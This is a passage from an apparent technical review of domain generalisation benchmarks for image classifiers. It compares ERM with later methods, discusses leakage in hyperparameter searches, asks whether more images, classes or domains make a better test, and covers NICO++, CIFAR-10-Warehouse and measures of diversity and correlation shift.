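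ERM also did well against earlier published results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM averaged 81.9 across Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome, while the best previous scores on each dataset averaged 81.6. On PACS, however, their ERM scored 85.5, below the 87.8 published for RSC. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves, it scored 85.2, or 86.2 with the oracle. Both they and the RSC paper used a ResNet-50, so the backbone does not explain why their RSC scores were lower than the published one.

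Changing the backbone had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. ERM with augmentation averaged 62.8 on a ResNet-18 and 66.6 on a ResNet-50, a gain of 3.8 points. These averages include the two digit sets, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same small network throughout and most methods nearly tie. Without the digit sets, the larger backbone adds 5.3 points, while switching from ERM to CORAL adds 1.3.

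Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cautioned that a claim that some algorithm does not beat ERM can hold only for a particular set-up, and they left it to the reader to judge whether theirs is relevant. Stronger implementations of the same algorithms might beat ERM. Many of the algorithms can also imitate ERM, as CORAL can with a small λ, so similar scores are likely when the hyperparameter search includes such settings. They advised practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

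### Later methods that beat ERM

Several later methods did better on the five non-digit datasets. Most of them average weights or keep the network close to its pretrained state. *SWAD* (2021) averages a network's weights over part of its training to reach a "flat minimum", a region where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022) introduced MIRO, which encourages the fine-tuned features to retain information from the pretrained ones. DiWA averages the weights of many separately fine-tuned networks.

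Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, asked how much of this progress a better baseline could match. ERM++ still minimises the average loss but changes other parts of training. They trained until accuracy on the validation images stopped improving, then trained again with those images included. They also started from better ImageNet weights, trained the new final layer before the rest, and averaged the network's weights during training.

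In a comparison using a ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 68.9, while the older ERM averaged 64.2 and the best earlier combination, MIRO with SWAD, averaged 68.1. Teterwak and colleagues then added the earlier methods to ERM++.

| Method added | Gain over the older ERM (points) | Gain over ERM++ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| MIRO | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| DiWA | 3.8 | 0.4 |

(The SWAD comparison uses a version of ERM++ that does not train on the validation images, because SWAD needs them.)

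Most of the gains disappear, but for SWAD and DiWA this is partly because ERM++ already averages weights. When Teterwak and colleagues removed the averaging from ERM++, its score fell by 3.0 points, the largest drop from removing any component. Going back to the older starting weights lowered the score by 1.3 points, and leaving out the validation images lowered it by 1.2. So weight averaging does improve on plain ERM, and it is part of the reason ERM++ is a stronger baseline.

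Starting weights affect benchmark scores, but weights with higher ImageNet accuracy do not always score higher. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had suggested that a pretrained network's ImageNet accuracy mainly determines how well it generalises to new domains. But when Teterwak and colleagues tried four sets of ResNet-50 weights, the standard set had the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 76.1%, and averaged 66.6 on the benchmarks, while a newer set with an ImageNet accuracy of 80.4% averaged 62.3.

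MIRO's reported gains also depend strongly on the baseline. With a vision transformer (a different type of image network) pretrained by CLIP on 400 million captioned images, MIRO averaged 73.7 and ERM 61.1, a gap of 12.6 points. With MoCo v3, which pretrains on unlabelled images, the gap was 1.3 points. ERM's score with CLIP was unusually low, below its score with an ordinary ResNet-50. ERM++ averaged 76.9 from CLIP weights, so better training alone was enough to exceed MIRO's score.

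### Results from 2025 and 2026

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues re-ran several methods in 2025 under the same conditions. Plain ERM with a ResNet-50 averaged 67.8 on the five datasets, compared with 63.3 in the original DomainBed study. The new score was also higher than the 66.9 published for SWAD and the 67.3 that CORAL scored in the new runs.

Longer training and a far narrower hyperparameter search probably explain much of ERM's improvement. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and chose from only three learning rates. Yu and colleagues note that 5,000 steps are too few for the training loss to settle on that dataset.

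DiWA scored 1.2 points higher than this stronger ERM, and the new method, High-rate Mixout, scored 1.3 points higher. High-rate Mixout resets a random 80% of the convolutional filters to their pretrained values at each training step. Almost all of its gain came from Terra Incognita, where it scored 58.4 and ERM scored 52.6. On PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, it averaged only 0.2 points more than ERM. DiWA's lead on those four was 0.7 points, but it required 18 times as much training.

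Many papers still compare a new method with old baseline scores. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 73.0 for its method on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, compared with 68.9 for ERM. That ERM score matches the one from the 2021 DomainBed study. On the same four datasets, ERM averages 72.6 when re-run by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, and ERM++ averages 73.4. The training set-ups differ, so these figures don't show which method is best, but they make it doubtful that the new method is four points better than well-tuned ERM.

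Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, changed only the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. ERM averaged 62.9 with ordinary gradient descent, 63.3 with Adam, the usual choice, and 66.9 with their new optimiser. However, they took the scores for the older optimisers from another paper. Gradient descent scores 68.5 on OfficeHome in those results, but 51.3 in their own timing experiment after the standard 5,000 steps. This 17-point difference makes the baseline a poor basis for judging a four-point gain.

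Changing the backbone can also affect the score more than a new method does. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), plain ERM with a small vision transformer averages 61.9 on PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. The best of the listed ResNet-50 methods also averages 61.9, and ERM with a ResNet-50 averages 59.8. The transformer is better on three of the datasets but 5.2 points worse on Terra Incognita.

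*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome with a frozen backbone. Freezing makes it easier to isolate the effect of a training objective. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole ResNet-18 and held out the PACS photos, their method scored 95.0 and ERM 95.1. Photos are the easiest PACS domain and leave little room for improvement, but the result still suggests that gains with a frozen backbone may not carry over to normal use.

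### The leak that remains in the hyperparameter search

Training-domain validation prevents researchers from using test images to choose among their 20 networks, but they can still use those images to decide which 20 combinations of hyperparameters to try. Suppose a researcher tries many learning rates, sees which do well on sketches, and then publishes a search over only those values. The final choice uses no sketches, but the researcher used them to set the search range. In the extreme case, the range contains only the combination that did best on sketches, so training-domain validation has to select the same one as the oracle.

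Researchers can have legitimate reasons to narrow a hyperparameter search, mainly the compute needed to train so many networks. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* follows DomainBed's procedure but fixes the learning rate and batch size and tunes only the settings specific to its own method. *Moment Alignment* (2025) tries five combinations instead of 20. It also uses test-domain validation for its main results, arguing that practitioners would rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the target domain. That is a reasonable account of practice, but it changes the problem because the target domain is no longer unseen.

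*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) takes a stricter approach, choosing two of its method's settings by validation accuracy on PACS and keeping them for every dataset and backbone, even where further tuning might have raised the score.

Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several domains, because it is harder to find hyperparameters that happen to suit all of them. They tested this on DomainNet and on NICO++, a set of 88,866 photos in 60 classes whose six domains are contexts such as grass, water and dim light. They split each dataset's domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They defined leakage as the difference in accuracy between the model chosen by the oracle and the model chosen by ordinary validation. They used the oracle to choose a single model for one, two or all three test domains at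 a time.

| Test domains | Leakage with one test domain (points) | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: Quick Draw, photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Leakage could not have increased, because an oracle that may choose a separate model for each domain has an average accuracy at least as high as that of any single model. The experiment therefore shows only how much leakage fell, which was between 35% and 79% with three test domains. The leakage figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for published papers, since the oracle uses the test scores of every model, while a narrowed search range usually passes on less information. Even so, leakage of 0.8 or 1.3 points is as large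 as many gains that papers report.

Holding out two domains at a time requires a dataset with many domains. PACS has only four, so this would leave two for training. When Yu and colleagues re-ran ten algorithms, they therefore held out pairs of domains only on DomainNet and NICO++. To reduce leakage from pretraining, they also replaced the usual pretrained weights with weights from self-supervised training, which uses no labels.

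SWAD came first in the old ranking and in both new ones. It led ERM by 3.3 points in the old ranking and in the new ResNet-50 ranking, and by 2.0 points in the new vision transformer ranking. RSC rose from seventh to second in both new rankings, while Fishr fell from third to below ERM in both. But with the vision transformer, the methods in second to ninth place were all within 0.8 points, and RSC was only 0.2 points above ERM, which came fifth.

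## Whether more images, classes or domains make a better test

New methods often beat ERM by a point or less. A larger benchmark could help show whether such a lead is real, but adding images, adding classes and adding domains each change scores in a different way.

### More images

Any accuracy measured on a finite set of images is partly luck. If a classifier is right on a share p of all the images that a domain could contain, and a researcher tests it on N of them, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

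√(p(1 − p)/N).

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz test on 80% of the held-out domain, or about 3,100 images for the PACS sketches. At ERM's accuracy of 79.3%, the standard error from the choice of test images is 0.7 points. For the average over all four PACS domains, it is about 0.4 points. The published average is 85.5 ± 0.2, but the ±0.2 comes from three runs that mostly share the same test images, so it leaves out most of this sampling error. On Quick Draw, with about 138,000 test drawings, the standard error is below 0.1 points.

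Halving the standard error of measured accuracy takes four times as many images, so adding images to an already large domain makes the measurement only slightly more precise. More images can help much more for individual classes that have few. SUN09, one of the VLCS domains, has only 21 bird photos, so if a classifier's true accuracy on birds is 70%, its measured accuracy on those photos has a standard error of 10 points.

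More images also let researchers train a network from scratch instead of using a pretrained backbone. Yu and colleagues did this only on DomainNet and NICO++, because the other common benchmarks were too small. For someone worried about what data a backbone was pretrained on, this may be the best reason to want a large dataset.

However, extra images from the same domains do not reduce the uncertainty about accuracy on other kinds of pictures, such as woodcuts or X-rays.

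### More classes

More classes make the task harder even if the domain does not change. Random guessing would score 20% on VLCS, 14% on PACS, 1.5% on OfficeHome and 0.3% on DomainNet. A long list of classes is also more likely to contain pairs that look alike.

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of adding classes by training several domain adaptation methods on DomainNet's paintings and testing them on its photos, with the number of classes rising from 20 to 345. Every method got worse, but at different rates. Self-Ensembling was the best with few classes and the worst with more than 150. So the method that does best on a benchmark with few classes can be the wrong choice for a task with many.

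The table below compares DomainNet scores with within-domain accuracy to show how much of a low score is due to domain shift. The first column of figures comes from Yu and colleagues' leakage experiment, which used three training domains and three test domains at a time. The second comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained and tested a ResNet-152 within each domain.

| Domain | Domain not in training (%) | Trained on the same domain (%) | Difference (points) |
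|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 58.2 | 71.0 | 12.8 |
| Infographics | 19.2 | 36.1 | 16.9 |
| Paintings | 47.5 | 68.1 | 20.6 |
| Quick Draw | 11.1 | 69.1 | 58.0 |
| Photos | 60.8 | 81.3 | 20.5 |
| Sketches | 48.0 | 65.2 | 17.2 |
| Average | 40.8 | 65.1 | 24.3 |

The comparison is rough because the two sets of networks differ. The average in the first column is 59 points short of perfect, and about 35 of those points are missing even when the network has trained on the domain it is tested on. Domain shift accounts for at most the other 24 points, and that difference falls to 17.6 points without Quick Draw.

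ERM scores 85.5 on PACS, so shift can lower accuracy there by at most 14.5 points. The shifts in DomainNet, excluding Quick Draw, may therefore be only slightly larger than those in PACS, even though the headline scores differ by 45 points.

### More domains

A benchmark needs many domains to support a claim about unseen domains in general. ERM's accuracies on the four PACS domains are 84.7%, 80.8%, 97.2% and 79.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. If these domains were a random sample from a population of domains, the standard error of the mean accuracy would be 8.1/√4, or about 4 points, which is 20 times the reported standard error of 0.2. A 95% confidence interval for the average accuracy on new domains would run from about 73% to 98%.

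This calculation is only an illustration, because the PACS domains are not a random sample. Nobody has defined the population of domains that a benchmark might sample from, and it isn't obvious how to. But the calculation does show that the ±0.2 is a poor guide to performance on new domains. It measures how much the average would vary if someone trained again and tested on the same four domains. Leaving out photos would lower the average from 85.5 to 81.6.

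Comparisons between two methods are less uncertain, since a domain that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The published scores for RSC are 3.2, 1.3, 0.7 and 4.1 points higher than ERM's on the four PACS domains. The average difference is 2.3 points, with a standard error across domains of 0.8. With only four domains, the 95% interval still runs from just below zero to almost 5 points.

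Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, derived a bound in which images and domains play separate parts. They assume that the training domains and the new domain are independent draws from one distribution over domains. Suppose there are n training domains with m images each, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected loss on a new domain exceeds the training loss by no more than

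3√(ln(2/δ)/2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

plus two terms for how flexible the model is, one of which depends on mn and the other on n. Extra images shrink the first term above, but only extra domains shrink the second.

For PACS, with three training domains of about 2,000 images each and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 2.35. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. Getting the second term below 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains. Upper bounds like this are often very loose, and classifiers trained on three PACS domains do far better than the guarantee. The form of the bound is more useful, because it shows that adding images can't make up for a lack of domains within the bound.

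The same paper uses the variance of the loss between domains to extend the bound from the average domain to nearly all domains. If the PACS mean and standard deviation were the true values, the inequality behind this step would guarantee accuracy above 61% on at least nine domains in ten. An average of 85.5% is therefore compatible with much lower accuracy on some domains.

### A lower limit on the number of training domains

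An upper bound doesn't show whether a better method could work with few domains. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), Wang, Wu and Zhang proved a limit that applies to every method.

In their set-up, all domains contain the same m images, each with one of two labels, which can differ between domains. A number h between 0 and 1 sets how consistent the labels must be. At h = 1, an image has the same label in every domain, while at h = 0 both labels may be equally likely. The learner sees E training domains, with unlimited data from each, and tries to match the best possible classifier, which gives every image its most common label across domains. The excess error is how much more often the learner is wrong than that classifier.

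Let V be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, meaning the largest number of images that the family can label in every possible way. If E ≥ V ≥ m, then for any method there is some distribution of domains on which its expected excess error is at least

c × min( (m − 1)/(Eh), √((m − 1)/E) ),

where c is a fixed positive number.

When the domains disagree a lot, the excess error shrinks like 1/√E, where E is the number of training domains, so halving it takes four times as many domains. When they mostly agree, it shrinks like 1/E, so twice as many are enough. More data from the same domains doesn't help, because the learner is assumed to have an unlimited supply already.

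Wang and colleagues compare this requirement with the number of domains in existing benchmarks. The seven DomainBed datasets have three to six domains each. Seven datasets from WILDS, a collection based on practical tasks, have between five and 120,084, and most have fewer than 100. Wang and colleagues conclude that a lack of training domains explains why specialised methods do not beat ERM.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem. The proof gives no value for c, so nobody can use it to calculate how many domains PACS would need. The condition E ≥ V also fails for large networks on all of the image benchmarks, although having fewer domains can't make the worst case easier. The main problem is that the proof uses concept shift, in which the domains contain the same images with different labels, whereas in PACS the images change and the labels mostly keep their meaning. Wang and colleagues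 list domains with different images as a case for future work, and note that it is common in practice.

The experiments used only Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, where a researcher can make a new domain by choosing another colour rule or angle. On Colored MNIST, ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four training domains to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192, so most of the gain came from the first six extra domains. The ceiling is 75%, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.

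Two features of these experiments favour the theory. Each added domain brought thousands of extra training images, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more domains from the effect of more images. The test domains also lay in the middle of the training range. In the colour experiment, the test domain had no link between colour and label, while the training domains had links of random strength in both directions. With enough domains, these links roughly cancel in the pooled data, and ERM learns to ignore colour. Adding photo and painting domains may not help in the same way with sketches, which do not lie halfway between the two.

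### DomainNet as a test of methods

One argument for DomainNet is that it separates methods far better than the smaller datasets do. Among the 14 methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared, the best and worst were 2.1 points apart on VLCS, 3.7 on PACS, 4.4 on OfficeHome and 18.1 on DomainNet.

Most of the 18.1 points come from methods that failed outright. CORAL scored 41.5 on DomainNet, while MMD, which also penalises differences between the domains' features, scored 23.4 with a standard error of 9.5. Yu and colleagues found that MMD's training loss did not fall with the original range of penalty strengths. When they made the penalties ten times weaker and switched to a ResNet-50 with self-supervised pretraining, MMD scored 39.3, the same as ERM. The low score was therefore probably due to a failure to train, and is weak evidence about generalisation. Such failures are not limited to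 large datasets. With a vision transformer, MMD scored 64.4 on VLCS, where ERM scored 78.4.

Yu and colleagues' new results for ten methods with a ResNet-50 give a fairer picture.

| Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread (points) | Reported uncertainty per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 75.3 | 78.5 | 3.2 | 0.3–1.6 |
| PACS | 82.5 | 86.2 | 3.7 | 0.3–1.9 |
| OfficeHome | 57.3 | 62.6 | 5.3 | 0.1–1.0 |
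| NICO++ | 70.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 | 0.1–0.5 |
| DomainNet | 36.3 | 42.9 | 6.6 | 0.1–0.4 |

DomainNet still has the widest spread, but only by a small margin. Its main advantage is that its scores are less uncertain (last column). A one-point difference on DomainNet is several times the uncertainty of either score, while on PACS it could easily be noise.

This precision applies to DomainNet's own six domains. Their accuracies in the earlier table range from 11.1% to 60.8%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. By the same rough calculation as for PACS, the standard error over domains is 8.5 points. This is twice the figure for PACS, even though DomainNet has far more images and two more domains, because its scores vary much more between domains.

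Much of that variation comes from Quick Draw and infographics. The within-domain accuracy of 69% on Quick Draw shows that most of its pictures are readable, but it doesn't rule out the objection that many of the infographics are unreadable.

A network trained on the infographics reaches only 36% accuracy, but it had only about 100 training images per class. Li, Min and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* that CLIP labels 46.4% of the infographics correctly without any training on DomainNet, by comparing each picture with a short text for every class. It reaches 49.5% when it is fine-tuned on the other five domains and the new weights are averaged with the old. About half of the infographics are therefore recognisable, though CLIP may sometimes be reading a printed word instead of recognising the object. Peng and colleagues give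 accuracy only for networks, though human accuracy would be a good guide to whether the other half are recognisable.

CLIP scores only 13.7% on Quick Draw before fine-tuning and at most 24.6% after fine-tuning with MIRO or weight averaging, the two standard methods in the same comparison. Even a very broad pretraining set has not removed that shift. These results don't settle whether a robustness test should give hurried doodles a sixth of the total weight.

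### NICO++

Two newer datasets were built to cover more domains. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues collected 232,400 photos of 80 kinds of animal, plant, vehicle and object. Ten domains are common to all classes: water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each class also has ten domains of its own, which might be an action, a colour, a camera angle or an accompanying object. The team searched for more than 32,000 combinations of class and context, and kept a photo only if two annotators agreed on both labels. The public part of the dataset has six of the ten common domains.

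Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way of measuring how good a benchmark is. They want a large covariate shift, so that the test is hard, and a small concept shift, so that it is solvable. Their measures work as follows:

- For covariate shift, take any two classifiers and compare how often they disagree in the training domain and in the test domain. The measure is the largest difference that any pair of classifiers can produce.
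- For concept shift, take the labelling rule of each domain and count how often the two rules disagree, first on images from the training domain and then on images from the test domain. The table gives the larger of the two rates.

| Benchmark | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.523 |
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.537 |
| OfficeHome | 0.238 | 0.505 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.612 |
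| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.192 |

NICO++ scores best on both measures. Its covariate shift is about the same as that of PACS and DomainNet, given uncertainties of 0.03 to 0.05. This suggests that changing the background can shift the data as much as changing the style.

The concept shift figures are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues proved that

test error ≥ concept shift − covariate shift − training error.

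For PACS, this would mean a test error of at least 21%, minus the training error. ERM's actual error on PACS is 14.5%, and SWAD's is 11.9%. The estimate is probably too high because nobody can observe a labelling rule directly, so Zhang and colleagues used a network trained on each domain in its place. If a network trained on photos mistakes a sketched horse for a dog, the measure counts the mistake as a difference in what the label means. Some of the "concept shift" in PACS is therefore probably ordinary failure to generalise. The low figure for NICO++ may partly reflect that networks generalise more easily from one set of photos to another.

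In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on four public domains and tested on the other two, repeating this three times. ERM averaged 77.4%, and the best of 19 other methods averaged 79.2%. A network trained on data from the test domains reached 89.3%, which leaves room to improve by about ten points. ERM's accuracy also varied less across random seeds on NICO++, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, compared with 0.57 on DomainNet and 0.82 on PACS.

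ERM's accuracy on the six domains ranged from 71.0% in water to 82.3% on grass, which gives a standard error over domains of about 2 points, half the PACS figure. The estimate is more precise, but it covers a narrower range of variation because all six domains contain photographs.

The class-specific domains allow a test that isn't possible with PACS. Zhang and colleagues gave each class its own mixture of contexts, so that a context seen mostly with one class in training could appear with another in the test. ERM scored 74.2% on this test and 78.0% on a version without such misleading associations.

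### CIFAR-10-Warehouse

Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) used far more domains, 180, in *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*. The collection contains 608,691 images, slightly more than DomainNet, but only the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They made 143 of the domains by searching seven websites for a class name with a colour, such as "yellow dog", and sometimes the word "cartoon". They made the other 37 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Most domains have between 1,000 and 6,000 images.

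Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one to four separately collected datasets and tested it on all 180 domains. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 99% across domains.

| Training datasets | ERM, Google searches (%) | ERM, Google cartoon searches (%) | ERM, all 180 domains (%) | Best method, all 180 domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9 | 48.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 2 | 76.8 | 63.6 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
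| 3 | 88.2 | 70.6 | 83.5 | 85.1 |
| 4 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 89.0 |

Training ERM on four datasets instead of one raised its average accuracy by 15.6 points, while switching from ERM to the best method never added more than 2.6. This fits the view that training domains matter more than algorithms. The four datasets were generated pictures, generated cartoons, pictures from the search engine Yandex and cartoons from Yandex. Adding the second raised accuracy on cartoons by 15 points but did nothing for test images from ordinary searches, while adding the third helped those images most. This suggests that each dataset helped mainly with test images of its own kind, so the content of a new domain seems to matter more than the number of domains.

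The 180 test domains are also not independent, since red dogs and yellow dogs from the same website count as two domains. Testing on many domains does not remove the randomness of training. With a single training dataset, ERM's average over all 180 still had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs.

The number of domains can be even more misleading when software generates them. Sun and colleagues tested eight ways of predicting a classifier's accuracy on a new dataset without using that dataset's labels. For one network, the predictions were off by an average of 3.6 points on 188 artificially corrupted datasets and 6.7 points on CIFAR-10-Warehouse, even though the two collections have almost the same number of domains.

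### What small benchmarks are good for

The main argument for small datasets is that they need less compute. Testing a method with the full DomainBed procedure means training 240 networks on PACS, at 5,000 steps each. DomainNet requires 360 networks, and at the 15,000 steps each that Yu and colleagues used, that is 4.5 times as many steps in total. The 714 experiments in Peng and colleagues' DomainNet paper took more than 21,440 GPU-hours. A group with a few GPUs can test an idea on PACS, discard it and try another before a DomainNet run would have finished.

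Large datasets are also hard to build. Yu and colleagues point out that every domain has to contain the same classes, which gets harder with each domain added. They see image generators as a cheaper source of domains, but generated pictures may be too easy. In CIFAR-10-Warehouse, a model trained with ERM on four datasets labelled 98.8% of the ordinary generated pictures correctly, and Sun and colleagues note that these pictures tend to show one large, distinct object.

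Quick comparisons on a small dataset are only useful if they predict the results on a large one. Yu and colleagues report results for ten methods on both PACS and DomainNet. With a ResNet-50, the methods rank similarly on the two datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.82 with the usual pretrained weights and 0.73 with self-supervised ones. With a vision transformer it is only 0.27, and Mixup comes last on PACS but second on DomainNet. Most of the methods score so similarly on PACS with that backbone that their order is largely noise. A researcher could reasonably use PACS to drop a method that does several points worse than ERM, but not to choose between two that are half a point apart.

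## Which kinds of change the benchmarks contain

DomainNet has the most images, classes and domains of the four benchmarks, but its domains, like those of PACS and OfficeHome, differ mainly in style of depiction. VLCS contains only photographs, and its domains differ because the people who compiled its four source collections had different habits.

| Kind of change | Example | Standard benchmarks whose domains differ this way |
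|---|---|---|
| Depiction style | Photos to sketches | PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet |
| Framing and choice of subject | Single objects to street scenes | VLCS, OfficeHome |
| Camera or other sensor | One microscope scanner to another | VLCS, mixed with other changes |
| Place | One country to another | VLCS, to an unknown extent |
| Time | Older satellite images to newer ones | None by design |
| Weather and season | Summer to winter | None by design |
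| Population | One hospital's patients to another's | None |
| Rare subgroups | All patients to those with a rare condition | None by design |

OfficeHome appears twice because its Product and Real-World domains differ mainly in whether the object has a background. DomainNet has more styles than PACS, but it adds no new places, dates or populations.

The collections in VLCS differ in several ways at once. When a classifier trained on the other three does badly on LabelMe, the cause could be the cameras, framing, lighting or choice of subject, and the score doesn't separate their effects.

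The photos in all four sets vary in weather, season and country, but the domains don't separate them by these properties. A classifier that fails in fog would lose a little accuracy in every photo domain, and nobody would notice. NICO++ uses some conditions like these as domains, such as autumn and dim light. Failures on rare subgroups are also easy to miss. PACS happens to contain one such subgroup, its 80 sketched houses, which barely affect the standard score.

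### Diversity shift and correlation shift

The table above sorts changes by subject matter. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, sorted them by their effect on the data instead. They distinguish features that determine the label, such as the shape of an aeroplane, from features that do not, such as its colour or whether it is in the air. Features of the second kind can cause trouble in two ways:

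- Diversity shift: some feature values occur in only one of the two domains, as when the test photos have snow in the background and the training photos have none.
- Correlation shift: the same feature values occur in both domains, but their link to the label changes, as when most photos with grass show dogs in training but only half do in the test.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this division. It describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable related to both the feature and the label. A photo's location could be such a variable, since it affects both the background and which animals are likely to appear.

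To measure the two shifts, let p(z) be the probability of feature value z in the training data and q(z) its probability in the test data. Then

diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values z that occur in only one of the two, and

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σᵧ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over values z that occur in both and over all labels y.

For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z. Both measures range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either domain.

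For example, suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats, and z is the background.

| Background | Share of training photos | Share of test photos | Dogs among these, training | Dogs among these, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 50% | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Sofa | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Snow | 0% | 20% | – | 50% |

Only snow occurs in just one domain, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. For grass, the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" each change by 0.4, a total of 0.8, and the same is true of sofas. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × 2 × √(0.5 × 0.4) × 0.8, or about 0.36. A classifier that learned "grass means dog, sofa means cat" would be right 90% of the time in training and 50% in the test.

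Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to guess which domain an image came from, given the image and its label, much as Torralba and Efros did with whole datasets. They used the eight numbers the network computes for each image as z, estimated how these numbers are distributed in each domain, and applied the two formulas. As a check, they varied the colour rule in Colored MNIST. The estimated correlation shift fell steadily from 0.67 to 0 as the rule in the test data approached the one in the training data, while the diversity shift stayed at 0.

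### Where the datasets fall

Ye and colleagues measured three of the four standard benchmarks, leaving out VLCS, along with several other datasets.

| Dataset | Main change between domains | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Depiction style | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | Depiction style, background | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Depiction style | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
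| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| NICO | Link between background and label | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |

Ye and colleagues arranged the NICO and CelebA data to create correlation shift. In one NICO training set, the photos with snow show 400 vehicles and 10 animals, while in the test set they show 10 vehicles and 90 animals. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the task is to recognise blond hair. One training set has 11,671 blond women and 462 blond men, while the test set has 362 of each, so CelebA also tests performance on a rare subgroup, blond men.

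By these measures, the standard benchmarks contain very little correlation shift, so they hardly test whether a classifier has learned a misleading association, which is one of the main ways classifiers fail. However, the zero for PACS is weaker evidence of this than the zero for OfficeHome. Only feature values that both domains share count towards correlation shift, and the definitions imply that the two measures can't add up to more than 1. PACS has a diversity shift of 0.81, so its correlation shift could be at most 0.19, while OfficeHome's could have been as high as 0.83.

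Zhang and colleagues measured a concept shift of 0.537 for PACS, which appears to conflict with the results of Ye and colleagues. The results differ because Zhang and colleagues compared labelling rules on all the images of a domain, including those unlike anything in the other domain, while Ye and colleagues compared labels only where the features overlap.

The diversity figures are rough. The one for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum and has an error of 0.80, so it is almost uninformative. For PACS, single estimates with a different network reached 2.68. The ranking of PACS, DomainNet and OfficeHome does agree with their ranking by Zhang and colleagues' covariate shift. But Ye and colleagues also compared ImageNet with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and found a diversity shift of only 0.06, although PACS involves the same change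 from photos to art. One possible reason is that ImageNet already includes some pictures that are not photos, but a measure that gives such different values for similar changes needs careful interpretation.

A benchmark can have a large diversity shift without any change of style. Terra Incognita consists entirely of wildlife photos from one part of the United States, yet its measured diversity shift is higher than that of PACS. Its cameras stay in one place, so the background reveals the location. Ye and colleagues point out that these figures do not measure difficulty.

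### How the kind of shift affects the ranking of methods

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods, using a ResNet-18 on every dataset except Colored MNIST. They grouped the datasets by which shift was larger, with PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 in one group and Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO in the other. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy exceeded ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, and lost a point for each dataset where it fell below ERM's by more than that.

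| Method | Diversity datasets: accuracy (%) | Diversity datasets: points | Correlation datasets: accuracy (%) | Correlation datasets: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 71.1 | +2 | 61.4 | −1 |
| MMD | 69.7 | +2 | 68.5 | −1 |
| SagNet | 70.4 | +1 | 62.0 | −2 |
| ERM | 70.5 | 0 | 63.1 | 0 |
| CORAL | 69.5 | 0 | 61.5 | −1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | −1 | 73.0 | 0 |
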